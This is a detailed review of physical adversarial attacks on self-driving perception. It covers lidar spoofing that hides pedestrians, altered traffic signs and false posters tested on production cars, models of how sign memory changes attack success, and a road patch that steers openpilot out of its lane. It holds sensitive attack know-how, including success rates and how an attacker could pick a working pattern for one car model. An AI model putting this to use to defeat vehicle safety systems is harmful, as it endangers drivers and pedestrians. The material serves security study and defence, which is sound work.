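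The researchers' remedy, Caracetamol, removes flare from the picture and passes the result to a detector retrained on artificial images of emergency lights, which runs alongside the original detector. On YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles, Caracetamol raised the average confidence of one version of YOLO from 0.50 to 0.71 and narrowed the range of its confidence scores from 0.69 to 0.23. SSD's average confidence rose much less, from 0.49 to 0.56.

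### Laser pulses against a moving car

A lidar measures the distance to an object by timing a laser pulse's trip there and back, then multiplying half that time by the speed of light. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points, which software searches for cars and people. Attackers with their own laser can add false points to make an object appear, or overwrite real points to hide one.

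Early attempts to fake an obstacle with a laser, without regard to the car's software, failed. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 study, describes several such failures against the lidar software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. A real car returned many more points, over a much wider area, than the researchers could imitate with their laser.

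Later attackers gained much more control over the lidar points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked from up to 110 metres away a lidar travelling at 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS security conference, February 2025). In earlier physical tests, approaching targets had moved no faster than 5 km/h.

The car's speed matters because an attack that hides an object has to keep working as the car approaches. At 60 km/h, a car takes three seconds to get from 70 metres to 20 metres from a pedestrian. If its lidar scans ten times a second, the attacker has to suppress the pedestrian in about 30 successive scans, and a few clear ones could be enough for the car to brake. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists high continuity among the conditions for a removal attack to end in a collision, along with the car relying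 mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors. The laser also has to stay on a small, moving sensor, and at 100 metres an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres. An attack that creates a false object may need only a few scans to cause hard braking.

For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road. The lidar recorded data but did not control the car. A pedestrian stood two metres from the lane, and the attack device was at the roadside. The researchers tested six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each.

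The attackers targeted two newer lidars. The attack on the first, a Livox Horizon, did not require knowing where the lidar was scanning at any moment. The second, a Hesai AT128, marks its pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes. To overcome this, the attackers used rough knowledge of when it scanned the pedestrian's direction. The table compares the results at 60 km/h with how often the detectors missed the pedestrian without an attack.

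| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% missed | 24% missed | 100% missed | 0% missed |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

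With the Horizon, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack. Under attack, it almost never did until the car was within 20 metres. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car that detected the pedestrian only then would probably not stop in time. Beyond 20 metres, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time at every speed. These percentages are based on few scans, however. At ten scans per second, four runs at 60 km/h would yield about 24 scans between 20 and 30 metres, in which case 96% means a single failure.

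The paper's success rates for the AT128 overstate the attack's effect at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without it, so the attack made no measurable difference. It clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where it might delay braking but not prevent it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker close-range results to the attack device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's light, which it needed for timing.

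They also projected a false wall in front of a moving car fitted with an older lidar, whose scanning pattern they could predict exactly. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h and was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, the attack added about 1,000 false points on average. They infer that a self-driving car would brake hard, but at this speed they only counted points and did not observe a car's response.

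Sato and colleagues observed a collision at low speed with a close replica, a small development vehicle called PIXKIT that ran the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV when there was no attack, but under attack it did not detect the obstacle and drove into it. They limited this test to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when a false wall appeared, and it stopped and did not move for as long as the attack lasted.

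These closed-loop tests produced system-level failures, which few lidar studies have done. But the software detected obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, a fixed geometric method rather than a neural network, so the crash shows only that a laser can defeat a sensor and the driving software that depends on it. In the tests against neural networks, a human was driving. No test combined high speed, a learned detector and a vehicle that drove itself.

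Sato and colleagues classify their attacks as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much the attacker knows about the lidar's scanning. None required the detection network's parameters, so all are black-box with respect to the model. The attacker still needed some knowledge of the sensor for two of the three, and far more skill on site than someone using a projector.

A car could detect a removal attack because it leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, similar to radar jamming. Sato and colleagues suggest that the car could respond by slowing down. Cameras and radar might also reveal the hidden object, although the team's test vehicle relied on lidar. The team told companies that build highly automated cars about the attack, and notes that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have defences unknown to outsiders.

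### What an attacker gains from controlling time

An attack that hides a real object has to last longer than one that makes a false object appear. A false stop sign has to last only until the car treats it as real, which took the Tesla less than half a second. A pedestrian has to stay hidden until the car can no longer stop, which at 60 km/h takes several seconds. Flashing lights are poorly suited to hiding a vehicle, because the detector gets another look at it more than once a second. They would cause a crash only if the software needed a longer uninterrupted view, or if the driver and every other safeguard failed as well.

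The lidar attack needed persistence to work, but persistence didn't add to the harm. The attackers had to follow the car with a laser to get the lasting effect that a sticker has by staying in place. Controlling the timing of the phantoms mainly helped conceal them. Neither result shows that attacks which exploit time generally do more damage, although choosing the moment could still matter. For example, a billboard could show a stop sign when another car is close behind, but the phantom tests involved no such traffic.

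The evidence on access is clearer. The phantom study shows that black-box access was enough to make a production Tesla brake and a Mobileye unit give false information. That evidence covers two suppliers, and Tesla has since replaced the software tested. The emergency-light study did not test a production system, so it adds no firm evidence about them. The lidar study shows that an attacker with physical control over a sensor can succeed without knowing the model, at least on a replica and when nobody is trying to detect the attack.

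Tesla's response to the sticker attack, that a driver can always take over, is also less reassuring when the error is a sudden stop. The driver can press the accelerator, but only after noticing the braking and judging that it is a mistake. By then the car has slowed, and whether there is a collision may depend on the driver behind.

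## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

Researchers have tested altered traffic signs on more production cars than they have road stickers, projections or lasers, nearly always without access to the cars' internal systems. They computed a pattern with their own software, printed it and drove an unmodified car past it. They also found that many cars store the signs they detect, which changes what an attack can achieve if it works only part of the time.

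### Tests on one model at a time

The security company McAfee published the best-known test in February 2020. Its researchers used two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, that read signs with a Mobileye camera. They built their own sign classifier and worked out which stickers would make it misread a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign. Stickers of this kind also made the Teslas display a limit of 85 mph (137 km/h). The team then reduced the number of stickers, checking the display as it went, until a single short strip of black tape was enough.

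The misreading could also change the car's speed, because drivers of these Teslas could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the displayed limit. When the researchers tried this on the road, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) therefore overstates the result. The attack also needed an inattentive driver, who would have to activate the function and ignore a displayed limit of 85 mph.

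The tape was a non-sequential attack, and the team needed only black-box access to the Teslas. The team started with its classifier but found the simplest change that worked by trial and error on the car. This fits Marchiori and colleagues' view that simple alterations can do better than patterns computed on a surrogate. It is unclear how many cars the tape would have fooled. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, although McAfee describes that testing as very limited. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reports that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

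In an earlier experiment with many more signs, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) computed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on classifiers they had trained themselves. They showed the signs on a television to a camera connected to a different classifier, and kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the viewing positions. They chose some of these by hand, printed them and placed them around a test track. An unnamed production car then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and did so on almost every lap.

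That 40% applies to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so a freshly computed pattern would be much less likely to work. It also depends on what counts as success. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure when the car displayed nothing, although that would be a success for a hiding attack. They recorded a success when a sign froze the car's sign recognition for about a minute, an effect they had not expected and could not explain. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 800 metres in that time, so a printed sign designed without regard to time can evidently disrupt a car long after the car has passed it.

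In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) used the public detector YOLO v5 as their surrogate. Their hiding attack kept YOLO v5 from detecting a 40 km/h sign in 96.5% of video frames from a drive at 20 to 30 km/h. The same attack hid the sign from four other public detectors in 71% to 98% of frames. The team then drove an unnamed 2021 car past two altered signs, one designed to hide the limit and one to make the car misread it. The car normally displayed a limit just after passing a sign, but it did not display the 40 km/h limit after either one.

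Researchers have also tried an appearing attack on a Tesla Model 3. They asked text-to-image programs for stop signs that lacked features people rely on, such as the usual colour or the word "STOP". They held eleven printouts in front of the car's cameras, and eight appeared on its display as stop signs. They had picked the printouts by how strongly public detectors responded to them, but had not optimised them against any detector. The effect was less reliable when the distance changed. The teams that tested the 2021 car and the Tesla both confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

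### Three published attacks on four cars

None of these experiments could show whether another manufacturer's car would have reacted the same way. Wang and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, tried the same attacks on four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they don't say which four, but they list five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both.

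Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks because these disable sign recognition most directly. They chose the three published attacks of this kind that had worked physically on models other than their surrogates. Eykholt and colleagues developed one in 2018, Zhao and colleagues another in 2019, and Jia and colleagues the third. None of the code was public, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original surrogates, two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates. The rebuilt version of Zhao's attack had a success rate of 84.5%, compared with the published 60.5%.

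They computed each attack on two surrogates, either of which might resemble a car's secret network. YOLO v5 locates and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph (40 km/h) sign and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. The researchers judged the outcome by the car's display, which should show a stop sign before the car reaches it and a speed limit as the car passes the sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The study did not examine whether a sign missing from the display changed how a car drove.

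In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, Eykholt's attack computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's computed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. Both attacks failed when the surrogates were swapped. None of the attacks hid the 25 mph sign from any car.

The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the three original papers. The 6.67% is the share of drives in which a car never displayed the sign, while the 51.6% comes from tests on public models. That average includes a figure of 89.8% from Jia and colleagues, which is the mean share of frames in which their four public detectors missed the sign. Since that figure measures success against detectors alone, a lower one for whole cars was to be expected.

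The published transfer rates also did not predict which attack would work. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate but did not hide a sign from any of the four cars, even though it had worked on the 2021 car in their own tests. Eykholt's attack had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time.

The differences between cars matter more to an attacker than the average. Someone who wanted to hide stop signs from Car 2 could print all six patterns, drive past each in a car of the same model, and keep one that works. That would require only public software and a view of the dashboard. But trying to hide signs from passing traffic in general would fail with most of the cars tested. Black-box access was enough to defeat one function of one model, and the study gives no reason to think it is enough across most models.

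Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it includes all sales of the five named brands, although the team tested only four cars, and assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%.

### Cars that remember signs

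While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They parked each car, showed it a genuine roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and drove the car past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. If the car had stored a speed limit, it would display the limit as it passed the spot, while a stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car had passed.

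Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, while Car 1 had always lost it, even after 20 seconds. The three cars that retained the sign must have stored its position as well as its meaning, because they acted on it at the right place. This spatial memorization lasts far longer than an ordinary tracker's memory. The cars may also be able to retain a sign for more than 60 seconds, or one displayed for less than a second, since the test did not cover either case.

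Spatial memorization makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work whenever the car could otherwise detect and store the sign, but it makes adding a false sign easier, because the attack only has to succeed once. Wang and colleagues suggest that memorization may be a major reason why the hiding attacks failed, but the results for individual cars do not confirm or rule this out.

| Car and sign | Remembered the sign after 60 seconds | Combinations that hid the sign |
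|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The attacks fooled only one car, which had the memory. Car 1, the only car without it, resisted every attack. The scoring may explain part of this, because an attack counted as a failure if Car 1 displayed the stop sign even briefly before reaching it, so the attack had to work continuously there too. The patterns may also have failed to fool most of the cars' networks in the first place. Researchers would need to know what each car detected in each frame to tell these explanations apart, and the dashboards did not show that.

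Spatial memorization might help an attacker who shows a false sign only briefly, because the car could act on the sign after it is gone, when neither the driver nor a later camera frame could reveal the mistake. The delay would usually be a few seconds for a moving car, because it soon reaches the stored position. Wang and colleagues tested memorization only with genuine signs, so nobody has yet shown such an attack on these cars.

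### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues use an example to show how badly a success rate averaged over frames can mislead. Suppose an attack always works in one half of the car's approach to the sign and never in the other, so its average success rate is 50%. If it is a hiding attack, a car with spatial memorization will detect the sign in the half where the attack fails and remember it, so the true success rate is 0%. If it is an appearing attack, the car will detect the fake sign in the half where the attack works and remember it, so the true rate is 100%.

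Their two formulas extend the idea to attacks that work some of the time. SysHA is the probability that a hiding attack succeeds at the system level, and SysAA is the same for an appearing attack. The formulas use five quantities:

- d is the distance, in metres, from which the car would normally detect the sign.
- v is the car's speed in metres per second.
- t is the shortest time, in seconds, in which the car can detect and memorise a sign.
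- n is the number of equal stretches into which the researchers divide the distance d when they measure the attack.
- fᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch number i, measured as a share of frames.

The car travels vt metres in time t, so the approach contains d/(vt) segments. The car has one chance to memorise the sign in each segment, so a hiding attack must succeed in all of them. If the segments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the attack's success rates in each segment.

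Researchers usually measure success over stretches of a convenient length, such as five metres, which need not match the memory segments. Each of the n stretches contains d/(nvt) segments, and the formula gives all of them the same success rate, fᵢ. Stretch i therefore contributes fᵢ multiplied by itself d/(nvt) times. Multiplying the contributions of all the stretches gives:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)), for i = 1 to n

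An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The probability of failure in one segment is 1 − fᵢ, so the same reasoning gives the probability of failing throughout. Subtracting that from 1 leaves the probability that the false sign appears at least once:

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)), for i = 1 to n

A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph, or 48 km/h) covers 6.7 metres in half a second. If it can detect a sign from 30 metres and memorise it in half a second, the approach contains about 4.5 segments of that length. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability in each segment has a 0.9^4.5, or about 62%, chance of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack that produces a false sign with only 10% probability in each segment has a 1 − 0.9^4.5, or about 38%, chance of doing so at least once.

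These results depend heavily on t, which only the manufacturers know. The memory test shows that one second is long enough, but not what the shortest sufficient time is. In the example, the 90% hiding attack succeeds about 79% of the time if the car needs a full second, but less than 1% of the time if it needs only 0.05 seconds, which is one frame at 20 frames per second.

Driving speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds. At the 5 mph of the rooftop tests, the car in the example would have about 27 chances to memorise the sign, and the 90% attack would succeed only 6% of the time. If the formula is right, slow driving made the tests much harder for a hiding attack than ordinary traffic would be. Some of the 28 failing combinations might work at normal speed, although faster driving also blurs the image and changes what the camera records.

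### Published attacks recalculated

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to printed stop-sign attacks that they tested outdoors on public detectors. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. In the table, "white-box" refers to the detector the original researchers designed the attack for, and "transfer" refers to an average over six other detectors.

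| Hiding attack | White-box, by frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, by frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly over even one range of distances. In the white-box test, Eykholt's attack hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that missed the sign from farther away would probably have detected it in that range. SysHA does not account for whether the car could still stop in time. At 30 mph, a driver alerted 10 metres before a stop sign could not stop at it.

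Two of the attacks have a higher SysHA in the transfer tests than on the detectors they were designed for, probably because the transfer figure averages six detectors with very different weaknesses. Putting the averaged frame rates for Eykholt's attack into the formula gives roughly 5%, not 14.5%. A few detectors that the attack fooled at nearly every distance probably raised the average. That would match the results on the cars, where one model was highly vulnerable to two of the patterns and the rest were not vulnerable.

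The three attacks have an average transfer SysHA of 12.6%, a low figure that Wang and colleagues see as consistent with the 6.67% they found on real cars. But they calculated the 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars drove at 5 mph, where the formula would give a much lower figure. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that memory explains the failures.

The difference between hiding and appearing attacks is much larger. Of the two attacks Zhao and colleagues had designed, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the appearing attack when counted by frame in the white-box tests. With memory taken into account, the appearing attack is more effective, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. In the transfer tests, the figures are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

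Memory can also make a technical improvement almost useless. Zhao and colleagues proposed nesting one pattern inside another so that a false sign would work both near and far away. Adding this to Eykholt's appearing attack raised the share of successful frames by about 22%, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at some point on almost every approach.

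A defence against a hiding attack therefore only has to reveal the sign long enough for the car to memorise it, while a defence against an appearing attack has to block the false sign at every moment.

### How far to trust the formulas

Both formulas treat the segments as independent, meaning that success in one does not make success in the next more likely. This assumption is doubtful because the printed pattern, the light and the car's network stay the same throughout the approach, so a pattern that fools the network from 20 metres will often fool it from 15.

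The car tests point towards dependence. All 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs, but a combination with a 62% chance of success in each run would do that only about 29% of the time if the runs were independent. The 28 combinations that always failed are weak evidence, since they may have had almost no chance of success. Still, no combination gave the mixed results expected from attacks with a middling chance.

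In the example, if success in one segment guaranteed success in all the others, the 90% hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the 10% appearing attack only 10%. If the hiding attack never failed in more than one segment per attempt, and the appearing attack never succeeded in more than one, the figures would be about 55% and 45%. The formulas give 62% and 38%, which lie between these limits. Success in one segment probably makes success in the others more likely, which would make hiding easier than SysHA suggests and appearing harder than SysAA suggests.

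Even so, an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one. For equal success rates, appearing is therefore never harder than hiding, whether or not the segments are independent, as long as the car has at least one full chance to memorise the sign. Wang and colleagues prove this for their own formulas. The assumption of independence affects only the size of the gap between the two.

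The formula also simplifies what happens within a segment, by treating the share of frames in which the attack works as the probability that it works for the whole segment. If a car has to detect a sign in ten consecutive frames before storing it, an occasional clear frame will not defeat a hiding attack, and SysHA will be too low. If the car stores a sign after a single clear frame, t is very short and hiding becomes almost impossible. An attacker without access to the software can't easily tell how many frames an approaching car needs.

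The formulas also don't cover attacks that make a car misread a sign, such as McAfee's tape. Wang and colleagues left these attacks to future work. If a car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, only the last reading before the car passes a speed limit sign matters.

The team tested the cars only in sunshine, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, with no other traffic. It ran each combination three times, which is too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that often works. The team estimates that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would change. The signs were temporary and not on any map, so the cars could not have recovered a hidden sign from stored data. On a public road, a car that checks its camera against a map might resist even the two attacks that worked.

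### False signs on two more production cars

If remembered signs favour appearing attacks, these should do better on production cars than hiding attacks have. The best evidence comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two members of the team had also worked on the four-car study. The team used a text-to-image program to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. Unlike the researchers who showed printouts to the Tesla, they adjusted each picture repeatedly until YOLO v5, their surrogate, classified it as the chosen sign.

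The team printed the pictures as posters and drove two production cars from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon. It placed the posters directly ahead and to the side, and made ten runs for each scenario. A person in the back seat watched the displays. One car's false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit, and the other's was a warning that children might be crossing. Overall, the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because it might otherwise have displayed a sign stored on an earlier run.

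This is strong evidence that black-box access was enough to put a false sign on the displays of two production cars. It does not show how either car would have reacted if its speed had depended on the sign. In a driving simulator, a false stop sign made by the same method caused an unnecessary stop in all ten trials, while three older attacks never did. Ma and colleagues say the older attacks failed because the simulated car recognised their patterns only at close range, too late to respond. A false sign that a car recognises only at the last moment can therefore count as a success under SysAA without affecting the driving.

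The 97% and the 6.67% from the four-car study differ in the direction expected from spatial memorization, but the cars, signs and methods of making the patterns also differed. The team had also designed the newer attack to transfer. To isolate the effect of memorization, researchers would have to test hiding and appearing attacks made by the same method on the same cars, including one without spatial memorization.

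Tests on public detectors were again a poor guide to real cars. In simulated scenes, Ma and colleagues found that the earlier text-to-image method fooled eight public detectors only 15.3% of the time when the picture lacked the word "STOP". Yet eight of eleven printouts made by that method had fooled the Tesla. The simulated scenes showed the pictures at many sizes and angles and against many backgrounds, which may explain part of the gap.

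Among 121 people who looked at pictures like those on the posters, 21% took them for real signs, so most could tell that the car was wrong. But only 41% thought that the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. A false stop sign fooled YOLO v5 in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a real car's memory would still make the attack certain to succeed at night, but they did not test the cars then.

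### Shadows that change during the approach

All the printed attacks above are non-sequential, even where the car's memory prolongs their effect. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues designed an attack for a series of images. They used a public collection of German traffic signs in which each sign appears in 30 frames taken as a car approaches. A program drew a shadow of the same shape and darkness on all 30 frames, enlarging it step by step.

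The team chose the shadow with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best candidates so far. It scored each candidate partly by the classifier's confidence in the correct sign, averaged over the 30 frames, and partly by how much the shadow changed which parts of the image another network relied on most. Adding the second measure raised the success rate by 11 to 19 percentage points.

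The attack's success rate depended on how many of the 30 frames in a test sequence the classifier had to misread. With the more effective of two shadow shapes, the classifier misread at least 17 frames in 87.5% of the sequences, at least 27 in 68.3%, and at least 29 in 56.9%. The strictest count is the most relevant for a car with spatial memorization, because 17 misread frames leave 13 in which the car might read and store the correct sign.

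MohajerAnsari and colleagues call the attack black-box because the search does not need the classifier's parameters. But the search does need the classifier's confidence scores, so the attack is grey-box by Shen and colleagues' stricter definition. An attacker targeting a production car would have to rely on the attack transferring to an unknown network, which the study did not test.

The attack would also be harder to carry out on a road than in the study's images. The researchers cropped every frame to the sign and scaled it to the same size before adding the shadow. A real, stationary shadow would cover the same part of the sign in every such frame, but the study's shadow grows relative to the sign, from 60% to 100% of its full size. To reproduce that, an attacker would have to enlarge the real shadow as the car approached, and it would then be the wrong size for a second car at a different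 distance.

The experiment did not include a shadow of constant size, so it cannot show whether the change over time made the attack stronger. It also involved no car or outdoor shadow, and the classifier processed each frame separately.

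## A road patch computed for a whole approach, tested on openpilot

A steering mistake immediately changes what a car's camera sees, because the camera turns with the car, whereas misreading a speed limit usually has little effect on the view. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed an attack around this feedback. They computed a pattern that looks like dirt on a repaired stretch of road and makes openpilot steer out of its lane.

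The Tesla stickers had worked at a junction without lane lines. Sato and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on clearly marked roads, where drivers are supposed to use lane centring.

### Why the frames depend on each other

The attacked version of openpilot processed 20 camera frames per second. In each frame, a neural network located the lane lines and predicted a driving path, and the software combined the two into a desired path. A controller then chose a steering angle to follow that path. Openpilot changed the steering by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees per camera frame, so the car could not adopt the new angle immediately.

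This limit makes a single misread frame almost harmless. Even if the controller commanded a 90-degree turn, the car would deviate by only about 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph (72 km/h) before the next frame arrived. But if every frame pushed the steering the same way for a full second, the car would drift about three-quarters of a metre off course, because the steering angle, heading and sideways movement all build up. So the patch has to fool the network in frame after frame.

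Each time the patch steers the car further left, the camera captures the next frame from further left and at a new angle. A pattern computed from a recording of a normal drive would be designed for views that the car no longer has once the attack starts to work. The patch never changes, but the attack is sequential because its design depends on the order of the frames and on the car's response to each one.

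openpilot also had a memory. Its network passed 512 numbers from each frame to the next, and its controller started from its previous solution. Sato and colleagues consider the steering limit more important, because without it a single badly misread frame could turn the wheels far enough to cause harm.

### Predicting what the camera will see

The search for a pattern takes thousands of rounds, far too many to drive on a real road. Sato and colleagues instead assume that the attacker drives the road once and records it. In each round, a program works through the recording as follows:

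1. It converts a recorded frame into a view from above and adds the current patch.
2. It shifts and rotates that view to match where the car would be under attack.
3. It converts the result back to the camera's perspective and runs openpilot on it to get a steering angle.
4. It uses that angle to predict where the car will be at the next frame, and repeats the process with the next recorded picture.

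The prediction in the last step comes from a motion model:

Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, τₜ) + εₜ

Here Sₜ is the car's position, heading and speed at frame t, and τₜ is the steering angle. M is a standard simplified model that treats the car as a bicycle whose tyres never slide. It needs only published dimensions such as the wheelbase. The random error εₜ keeps the patch from depending on a perfect prediction.

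After each simulated drive, the program calculates how to improve the patch for each frame and averages these changes. It gives more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the picture, because the distant views would otherwise dominate. The calculation treats the car's positions as fixed, so the program accounts for how a new pattern would move the car only when it simulates the drive again.

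### A substitute for the steering angle

To improve the pattern efficiently, the program needs a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The program generally can't compute this gradient for the steering angle, the obvious result to increase, because the controller finds that angle by solving an optimisation problem of its own.

Sato and colleagues therefore chose a target one step earlier. The controller is designed to follow the desired path, so a path that bends further to one side should produce sharper steering. For an attack to the left, their objective in simplified form is:

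minimise −Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d) + λV

The curve ρₜ(d) gives the path's sideways position at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, with left as positive, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope. V measures how visible the added pattern is, and λ sets the weight of V. For an attack to the right, the first term changes sign. Because the network has a memory, each path depends on all the frames so far. The software uses a differentiable formula to fit the path as smooth curves through the detected points.

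A bent path is only a means of moving the car, so the researchers judged success by the car's predicted position.

They also restricted the pattern to shades of grey lighter than the asphalt and darker than the lane lines. In the main tests, they let the program alter half of the patch's pixels. Wherever the patch covered a real line, they redrew the line in the same place, so a person looking at the road would still see the correct lane.

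### Results on 80 recorded scenarios

The researchers took 40 ten-second clips, half of highways and half of local roads, from a public collection of drives between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 Toyota RAV4. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The target was openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

An attack succeeded if it moved the car far enough to touch a lane line within 2.5 seconds. For a car in the middle of its lane, the required distance is (L − C)/2, where L is the lane width and C is the car's width including its mirrors. That gives 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

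The faintest of three patterns succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, and the two more visible ones succeeded in all of them. When an attack succeeded, the car reached the line in about 0.9 seconds on average.

The researchers simulated these drives with the same kind of motion model they had used to design the patches, which could overstate the attack's success. To check this, they added errors to the car's movement. The patches still worked in 95% of scenarios when the car was, on average, a metre from its predicted position. They also started the car at different points across the lane, and the success rate never fell below 88%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the car's path precisely, although neither check covers sliding tyres or other effects that the model leaves out.

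The patch was 5.4 metres wide, which is wider than the lane, and up to 36 metres long. When the researchers used separate pieces covering about half of this area, the success rate was 93.8%. With 40% coverage, it fell to 76.3%.

### The comparison with attacks that ignore the feedback

The researchers compared their patch with two simpler attacks. One used the same lane-bending objective but applied expectation over transformation to a single camera frame, with random changes of position and angle. The other was a straight white line. The program tried the line in every allowed position and kept the best one.

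| Length of the attacked area | Patch computed for the approach | Patch computed for a single frame | Best white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

This is a rare comparison of a sequential and a non-sequential attack on the same driving software. The sequential attack did far better, and its advantage was largest on short patches, where the car has fewer frames in which to make errors.

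However, the two patches differed in how much of the approach they used, as well as in how they treated the car's response. For the single-frame patch, the program shifted the view by at most 0.735 metres on highways and 0.285 metres on local roads. A car at 45 mph travels about 18 metres in 0.9 seconds, so the program never prepared this patch for most of the views the car would have while approaching and driving over it. Some of the sequential patch's advantage must come from using more of the approach.

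Sato and colleagues did not test a fairer baseline, a patch optimised over every frame of the recorded drive but without updating the car's position in response to the attack. Their comparison therefore shows that computing a patch for the whole approach helps a great deal, but not how much of the benefit comes from modelling the feedback between steering and camera.

### Which parts were real

The researchers also tested the attack in a driving simulator, on a scale model and in a Toyota Camry fitted with openpilot, but no test combined a real patch with a moving car.

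| Test | Patch | Vehicle | Could the car's movement change what the network saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Digital | Motion model | Yes, through altered recordings |
| Driving simulator | Digital | Simulated | Yes |
| Scale model | Printed, 1:12 scale | None, only openpilot's camera unit | No |
| Toyota Camry | None, false lane data injected | Real | Yes, but the false data replaced the network's output |

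In the simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 drove towards a 70-metre patch from 18 starting positions. The car crashed in every run, hitting a concrete barrier on a highway at 65 mph (105 km/h) and an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. In many runs, the car started off-centre and openpilot steered back towards the middle before the patch took effect. Without an attack, the car strayed by no more than about two centimetres on average.

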